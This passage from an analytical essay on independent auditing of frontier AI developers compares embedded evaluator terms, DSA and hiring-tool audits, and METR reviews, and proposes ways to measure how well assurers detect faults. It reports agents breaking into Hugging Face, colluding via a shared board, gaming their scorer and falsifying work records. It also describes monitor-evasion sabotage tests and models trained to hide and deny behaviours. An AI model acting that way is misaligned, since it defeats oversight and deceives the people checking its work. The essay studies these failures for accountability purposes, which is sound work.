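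Confidentiality terms give developers another kind of control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Developers have secrets worth protecting, especially from rivals, but a detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, an assurer might find that a filter fails whenever a request is in Welsh, and have to negotiate how much it can reveal about the filter's design.

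People also move between developers and assurers. Brundage, for example, went from OpenAI to AVERI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day may hesitate to embarrass it. A developer could go further and buy the assurer. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down and is now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but other small research firms will know that such offers are possible.

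Developers' own staff can be an assurer's best source, but they need to feel safe talking. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, colleagues who are unsure whether it is safe to talk to assurers may decide not to.

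### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These promises addressed several weaknesses in earlier testing, because an evaluator inside the company can read internal records and ask the person who wrote them what they mean.

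Two people familiar with the negotiations between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Apollo Research's terms are among the most detailed in OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors.

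| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves people in advance, and Apollo can ask to speak to others |
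| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes over redactions | METR can challenge them in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR's arrangement is closer to what Amodei and Altman promised. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is flattering, because bank inspectors answer to a public authority and a bank can't ask them to leave. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI company and expects them to spend most of their time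 keeping up with the documents. His doubts are a good reason to start with the list of what METR did not examine and then read its conclusions.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights after its current review. Anthropic says new evaluators have to learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. But under this system, a developer decides how much to trust an assurer after reading its first report, which gives a new assurer a clear reason to be agreeable.

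Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty would not meet that standard. It could still do good work, but Accenture would risk its joint business with Anthropic, as well as the evaluation contract, by publishing something that damaged Anthropic.

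The terms at OpenAI drew stronger criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

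Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week. Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but a request for confirmation could reveal who had talked to Apollo. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would know where to be suspicious.

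The other assessments are also narrow. METR will study misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. An accountant would probably classify work done mainly for the client's own use as consulting, whatever its value to safety.

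### Possible remedies

#### Pooled fees and random assignment

Developers could pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire assurers and assign them at random. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of alternatives to direct payment, along with standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. If an AAL-2 audit costs a little over $1 million, $10 million a year would pay for audits of six developers and leave money for a second team to repeat part of each one.

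Finding enough assurers would be harder. An assurer needs months to learn how a large AI company works, so annual reassignment would waste much of its effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A non-renewable three-year term would give an assurer time to learn how the company works without having to please it. The assurer might still become too friendly with the company by the end of the term, as the studies of repeated factory inspections suggest.

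Developers' worries about secrecy make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This might protect trade secrets, but an assurer with only one client depends on that client more than one with five. It would also leave a public body with very few assurers to choose from, though the new laws provide for neither this restriction nor selection by a public body.

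#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and an assurer. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. An evaluator who can't join OpenAI for a year after assessing it has less to gain from being lenient. But so few people understand frontier models that a long wait would keep some of the best candidates out of assurance. A short wait might do little about friendships or about company shares that a former employee still owns. A rule about individuals also would not stop a developer from buying the assurer.

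#### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it doesn't disqualify any assurer. It lets readers judge how much a conflict of interest matters, though it doesn't remove the conflict. An assurer can also disclose the conditions of its work, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does. Critics could compare the terms at OpenAI with Altman's promise only because of announcements like this.

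The most useful disclosure may be that an assessment has begun. Suppose a developer commissions ten narrow reviews under terms that require its approval to publish. Three are unfavourable, and it approves only the other seven. Readers will see seven honest, favourable reports. If the developer had to list all ten publicly before the reviews began, readers would know that three were missing.

#### Insurers and public money

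An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a financial reason to find out whether its safeguards work. It might choose the assurer itself, or charge more if the developer refused an examination. This would probably work best for moderate, fairly common losses. If a policy pays at most $100 million and a disaster costs $10 billion, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss and has little reason to investigate that risk thoroughly. It could also keep the findings private, because it needs them to set a price and has no particular reason to publish them.

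Public funding frees the assurer from having to please a client, but it doesn't guarantee access, as the British institute's experience with GPT-5.5 shows. Officials may also be reluctant to embarrass an industry that their government is promoting. A tester with a legal right to enter and a protected budget would be more independent than anyone now examining these companies, although its staff could still later take jobs there.

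Some technical measures could help assurers stay independent regardless of who pays them. In a pilot by AVERI and Google, Google could not see the evaluator's test requests, according to Google DeepMind staff quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). However, a developer that cannot see the requests can still refuse to allow another test.

### Whether reputation is enough

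Some people think assurers can stay honest without any of this, because a clean report is worth buying only if readers believe it. An assurer with many clients and a long future would be foolish to risk its reputation for one client. Suppose it could keep $3 million of future fees by passing a false claim, but would lose $20 million of other work if anyone found out. It would then expect to earn more by being honest whenever the chance of exposure was above 15%.

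METR's terms at Anthropic fit this view. METR is well known for publishing doubts about developers' arguments, and it received more access and freedom than Anthropic's newer evaluators. Anthropic presumably wanted METR partly because people would believe what it wrote. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices, even in Gujarat's corrupt market.

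But an assurer can also build a reputation for leniency, and clients will pay for it. A developer trying to convince sceptical experts will look for a demanding assurer, while one that needs a report to satisfy a contract may prefer a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues add that recent American history suggests reputation does not keep reporting reliable without oversight, even in markets with only a few large firms.

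An assurer's reputation also depends on whether somebody discovers its mistakes. A customer or a rival assurer can retest a block rate and publish a different number, but an assurer that wrongly reports that a model has no hidden aims might keep its good reputation for years.

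## What AI audits and outside reviews have produced so far

A lenient assurer risks its reputation only if people read its reports. By late 2026, there were enough AI audits and reviews to compare. Such a comparison can reveal three signs of ritual compliance: assurers almost never reach an unfavourable conclusion, the examined company chooses the evidence, and nobody fixes the faults that are found.

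The early record of AI audits was discouraging. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They describe it as fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to action, such as a recall, a redesign, a ban or a change of company policy. Auditors without a contract could investigate whatever worried the public, but they struggled to get information and risked retaliation. Those with a contract typically wanted to limit the company's liability.

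A company can benefit from an audit that changes nothing. "Audit washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using an audit to make a system look acceptable when the auditor established much less. A software firm might advertise its product as "independently audited" when the auditor only confirmed that the firm had a complaints procedure. Ritual compliance doesn't require anyone to mislead the public, but it lets a company that wants to do so mislead people with a true statement.

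### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

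The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But none of the three duties requires an employer to stop using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A good ratio also doesn't show that the tool finds suitable people, since a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.

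For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published results. Of these employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Wright and colleagues could not show that any of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters read both the tool's score and the candidate's CV can decide that the score never mattered most. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, uses one in a way the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

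Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Employers also have some control over the evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law lets them leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose the omission. Under the rules, the auditor decides how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

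The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Few candidates were likely to complain anyway, because few employers had told them about the tools.

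The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same public documents and found at least 17 potential problems, though some may turn out to be innocent. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

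Local Law 144 shows all three signs of ritual compliance, even though its audit measures how a tool treats people rather than whether the employer has a policy. The measurement may well be sound, but employers largely decide whether to have an audit, the law attaches no consequence to a bad result, and for two years the regulator hardly looked for violations. The fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day is a serious penalty only if somebody finds the violation.

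### The yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced many detailed audits. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives a positive, "positive with comments" or negative opinion on compliance with each duty in the law, and recommends fixes unless the opinion is fully positive. The duties range from handling complaints to addressing the risks of recommender systems, the AI systems that choose what users see.

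Nineteen services published their first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in late 2024, and Deloitte counted almost 3,000 pages in total. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three of the "Big Four" accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the opinions in the first two rounds.

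| Opinions on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The table leaves out the duties on which auditors withheld an opinion, yet each column still adds up to 100%, so the audits look more complete than they were. KPMG interprets the trend as steady improvement. It may be right, but it is one of the auditors, and the share of negative opinions could also fall because auditors became more lenient or because a company replaced a strict one.

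Still, the audit results are hard to reconcile with the idea that paid auditors only provide reassurance. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. One received a fully positive opinion, one received a positive opinion with comments, and the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either. Forty-three percent of the reports were negative on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they have reported and to tell them how to appeal.

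Auditors did not always rely on examining internal controls. The auditor of the fashion retailer Zalando never considered the company's controls sufficient to support an opinion, so it tested compliance directly, sometimes in combination with the controls. For some duties, it reported that it still didn't have enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

#### What auditors would not judge

The results are much weaker on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to areas such as public health, fundamental rights and civic debate. These duties are the closest in the law to the claims AI developers make about catastrophic risk. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a precaution. Most then gave a positive opinion, with or without comments. When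 auditors did comment, they tended to ask for clearer policies and better records.

Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's contract with Meta said EY would not give opinions on what the law means. For Facebook, EY therefore copied the text of each duty into its report as the criterion and added Meta's definitions of vague words where Meta had supplied them. For example, Meta defined a "timely" decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. That definition may be reasonable, but it means the audited company helped set the standard. Publishing the definitions was still useful, because regulators and critics can now dispute them.

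EY's audits also seem to have missed a fault that an ordinary user could find. The law requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. Holznagel found no mention of this in the audits, and thinks EY missed it because it had never worked out what an effective choice would require. The Big Four reports he read also disclaimed any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platforms' algorithms. Auditors had a legal right to the relevant data, so lack of access doesn't explain this.

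The most striking gaps are in areas the European Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both reasoned that the Commission might have contrary evidence they had not seen. An industry group to which both firms belong had recommended this approach. Apollo Research also declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, but because its own tests could not answer the question. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it could have finished its work and warned readers that the Commission might know more.

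Auditors also assessed the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms assessed the rule that platforms must let influencers label advertising. All eight platforms passed, though the auditors interpreted the rule differently and some tested compliance much less rigorously than others. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found significant inconsistencies among four first-round audits of social media platforms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found significant problems in how auditors of the first 19 services verified what platforms disclosed.

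In the second round, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations. X's auditor cited the same investigations but gave a negative opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think that X had failed and Facebook had not.

#### What happened to the critical auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on duties under investigation, which the large firms would not do. It was also the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. To assess whether X's terms were written in clear language, it ran readability tests and named the ones it used. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI found that X had treated this policy purely as a precaution, without asking whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

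X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might later interpret the law differently. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. BDO gave X no negative opinions on the duties it did judge. Albert notes that some European audit laws require companies to change auditors regularly, so a switch is not improper in itself. But of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between rounds, and other auditors will have noticed that FTI lost X as a client.

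Some audits led to repairs. Google (2025) published an audit of its app store that separately labels partial failures that had since been fixed. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges and poor advertising transparency, and secured binding commitments from TikTok about advertising. Albert points out that the Commission bases its enforcement decisions on its own legal findings, so neither outcome shows that the audits led to enforcement.

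The DSA audits are therefore partly a ritual. Auditors found and reported failures where a duty was definite enough to test with a sample of cases, but where it was vague, they mostly examined documents and accepted the platform's own method. This suggests that the audits Illinois will require from 2028 are at risk of the same problem, because they will examine developers' plans for catastrophic risk, for which auditors have just as few settled benchmarks.

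### Outside reviews of frontier developers

The frontier developers agreed to the reviews described here without being legally required to, and each negotiated the terms. The evaluator METR began with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) and has since published several others. Three from 2026 show how much these reviews vary.

| | Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 (May) | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (August) |
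|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Non-public evidence, including the questions in a staff survey | About 1,300 records of agents' work, and over 70,000 of their messages and files |
| Time | About a month | About two months | Six days on site, for three people |
| Control over publication | Anthropic could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point | Anthropic could redact or veto; it did neither | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
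| Main disagreement | Weak evidence on hidden aims and on the limits of the model's abilities | The evidence did not support the conclusion | METR said the data were incomplete |
| Resulting change | Anthropic revised its report | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey | OpenAI supplied more data |

#### The survey of 16 employees

The May review shows most clearly what an outside reader can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none thought so.

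METR obtained the survey questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero. Staff could also see from the title that the survey concerned a specific safety threshold, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

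Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. Nobody contacted the other 11 to ask whether they had been too optimistic. One of the five never directly gave the answer Anthropic needed, but the company counted that person as agreeing. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

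METR published its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after the model's release. It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. This reasoning is sensible for Claude Opus 4.6 but would help much less with a new model, which has no record of public use before its release.

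In its reviews, METR grades the quality of the developer's reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the claim. Readers can therefore see when a claim is probably true but the developer has not shown it. This also makes audit washing easier to spot, such as when a company accurately quotes METR's agreement but omits its grade of the reasoning, which is more useful.

#### What the reviews changed

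Anthropic revised its sabotage report after seeing METR's criticisms, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions, recommended that people read the first, and listed the objections it had dropped. This disclosure largely addresses the worry that an assurer and a developer will quietly fix faults before anyone else hears about them.

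The review also revealed an error that readers of Anthropic's own documents could not have found. Anthropic told METR privately that there were methodological problems in Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could get harmful side tasks past a monitor. It said the true success rate was probably lower than the reported 18% (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)). METR found this slightly reassuring about the model but slightly worrying about Anthropic's other experiments.

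But the changes METR lists were all made to a document. Some were substantial, such as clearer statements of the abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR doesn't report that either review led Anthropic to change the model, its safeguards or who could use it. Anthropic may have had no reason to, since METR agreed with the main conclusion both times.

Britain's AI Security Institute seems to have affected a product more directly, since its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to announce a fix. But OpenAI's claim that it fixed the problem is also a safety claim, and the institute could not check it.

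METR has also tried comparing developers. In a pilot covering mid-February to mid-March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR about what they can't see, but METR has at least made a definite statement about it.

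#### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Platformer points out that nobody had required OpenAI to disclose so much. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the software that scored their test worked.

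OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators sent it a report with questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back. When they then noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set. A company that wanted only a ritual would have had little reason to do this. Even so, the three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

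OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the company's own inquiry and its plans to prevent another attack. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but it did not examine whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

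OpenAI also allowed only 30 quoted passages of the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private report had more than 100. The investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI released its own account on the same day (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and METR had not seen it beforehand or checked it.

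METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. A footnote in its report reveals more about its independence. METR says there that it depends on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. Few auditors admit to such influence, though one would expect it when an assurer needs the examined company's permission to do its work.

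Judged by the three signs, these reviews do better than the hiring audits and, on the hardest questions, better than the platform audits. METR published serious criticism and described its own limits in unusual detail. Its work is weakest on the second sign, because the developer chose the scope and supplied most of the internal evidence. The third sign can't yet be judged, because no published review has concluded that a developer was wrong about the overall risk and then followed up on the developer's response.

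### When the test causes the harm

The attack on Hugging Face began during a safety test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Two mistakes in the test's setup contributed to the attack. METR found that some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these tasks. The agents could also communicate through a shared software store that they needed for their work.

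OpenAI ran this test itself, but an outside evaluator measuring the same ability would also need a model with reduced safeguards, and would probably have fewer security staff to contain it. If the evaluator also works out of the developer's sight, as Brundage and his colleagues recommend, the developer is less likely to notice when the evaluator sets up the test badly.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read them. They had falsified parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale. But assurers who examine AI agents rely heavily on such records, and they have usually had to worry only about whether the company had altered them.

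## How to tell whether assurance detects failures

An assurer who relies on falsified records may write a clean report, and outsiders can't detect the mistake from the report alone. They need cases where they know something was wrong. Some come from accidents, and an overseer can create others by planting faults for the assurer to find.

### Audits before accidents

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, studied 44 reports on major accidents and looked for statements about what audits could have done but didn't. They identified nine kinds of failure and sorted them into four groups:

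- Audits misjudged how important a threat was.
- Known problems got worse, and the audits did not lead to action in time.
- People were confused about what the audits were for and what they covered, which made problems harder to manage.
- Audits paid too little attention to the most serious hazards. Some concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, and some missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

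Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". It is the closest to ritual compliance and the hardest to notice before an accident.

Failing to act on a known danger in time is a different problem from failing to detect it. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, describes the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180. Internal studies had recorded more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001, and managers received the findings. Auditors warned between 2002 and 2004 that people at the site did not understand the hazards well enough. These checks had detected the danger, so better detection alone would probably not have prevented the explosion.

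All 44 reports concern accidents, so they can't show how often audits fail or whether safer companies have better audits. The investigators also knew which warnings had turned out to matter. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for in AI assurance than as an estimate of how common they are.

### Probative blindness

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that raises people's confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The term describes a particular check on a particular occasion, so a good method can be blind if someone uses it badly.

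For example, GS Yuasa, which made the Boeing 787's batteries, scanned every battery for manufacturing defects and rejected fewer than 1%. In January 2013, batteries failed on two aircraft, one of them in flight. Investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show the defects they were supposed to detect.

GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through a battery cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to other cells, and concluded that it would not. It properly documented only one such test, which used neither the battery's final design nor its maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, relied on this conclusion, and Boeing relied on Thales. The American regulator reviewed Boeing's analysis without noticing the problem. Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both failures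 happened within the first 52,000. Each review made the conclusion look better supported but added little evidence about whether a failure could spread.

A check can also detect a danger that people then explain away. Before the 2010 explosion that killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, pressure rose during well tests that required constant pressure. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", tested a different pipe and accepted that result. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA managers wanted proof that a debris strike was dangerous, but did not demand equally strong proof that it was safe. Anthropic's staff survey had a milder form of this imbalance, since the company followed up only the unexpected answers.

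Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a shift of attention from safety to compliance, and a lack of time or money to fix whatever the check finds. An AI developer that commissions an assessment a week before a launch could easily meet all three. Rae and Alexander offer these conditions as cautious hypotheses because they too studied only accidents.

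Their definition of a blind check, one that leaves the organisation's beliefs unchanged, also fits a good test of a system that everyone correctly believes is safe. In their case studies, they avoid this problem by counting only checks connected with a cause of the accident. Where there has been no accident, they propose asking how often safety checks lead to significant changes in design or operations. That rate is worth publishing, but a low rate could mean either that the checks are blind or that there was little to find.

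### What a pass is worth

Suppose assurers examine 1,000 safety claims, of which 200 are false, and true claims always pass. An assurer that passes 90% of false claims will pass 980 claims in total, including 180 false ones, so 18.4% of the claims it passes will be false (180 ÷ 980). An assurer that passes only 30% of false claims will pass 860, including 60 false ones, so 7.0% will be false. Without any assurer, 20% of claims would be false, so the first assurer's approval only slightly reduces the chance that a claim is false.

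Readers need to know an assurer's detection rate, the share of false claims it catches. The first assurer's 98% pass rate doesn't show this, because a perfect assurer would also pass 98% of claims if 2% were false.

### Planted faults

An overseer can plant faults to estimate how often an assurer detects them. If the claim is that safeguards block at least 99% of prohibited requests, the overseer could loosen a filter for one customer in a copy of the system, or remove the worst test result from a copy of the developer's logs. It would give the assurer a mix of altered and unaltered copies without saying which were which. Without the unaltered copies, an assurer that reported a fault in every copy would get a perfect score.

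If the assurer finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 70%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 88%. If 20% of claims are false, the chance that a passed claim is false is then between about 3% and 12%. Finding 70 of 100 planted faults would narrow this range to between about 5% and 9%.

These estimates depend on planted faults resembling real ones. An overseer will probably plant the kinds of fault it already knows about, which assurers also know to look for. If assurers found real faults only half as often as planted ones, the detection rate for real faults would be 35%, and the chance that a passed claim is false would be about 14%.

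In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

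The last column below shows what these success rates would mean if they were an assurer's detection rates and 20% of claims were false.

| Investigation | Success rate | Chance that a passed claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| Average across tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 16.3% |

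A real assurer might do worse than the agent, which knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might use the tools better. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a normal model.

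More access did not always help. One tool altered a model's internal computations to make it more honest, but the success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for conversation alone. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the agent followed false leads. The best tool used a second AI model to write varied prompts and needed no access to the model's internals. The AI Assurance Levels grade audits partly by how much access the assurer has, so readers have reason to ask for a measured detection rate as well.

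Human investigators have also taken such tests. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. This result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to 99%.

Testing an assurer by planting faults in 20 separate audits would cost $20 million if each audit cost $1 million, Brundage and colleagues' rough minimum for AAL-2. Hiding 20 smaller faults in one audit would cost much less, but an assurer that found three might guess that there were more. The overseer would usually need the developer's help to alter a private model, and would have to stop the developer from telling the assurer what had changed. The overseer would also have to secure any copy of the model with weakened safeguards.

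The exercise would become a ritual if the overseer used the same faults every year and assurers practised finding them. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models publicly, which helps other researchers but makes those models less suitable for testing assurers. The large difference between their easiest and hardest groups also shows why an assurer should not choose its own test.

### A second assurer working blind

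A second assurer can look for faults that nobody planted. It has to work without seeing the first assurer's findings, because they could influence its own. The people who reviewed the 787's batteries, for example, knew that others had already judged the batteries safe.

Comparing the two sets of findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both assurers missed. Suppose the first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, including eight of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are 15 in total. Together the assurers have found 14 different faults, so about one remains. If only three faults had matched, the same calculation would give a total of 40, with 21 still hidden.

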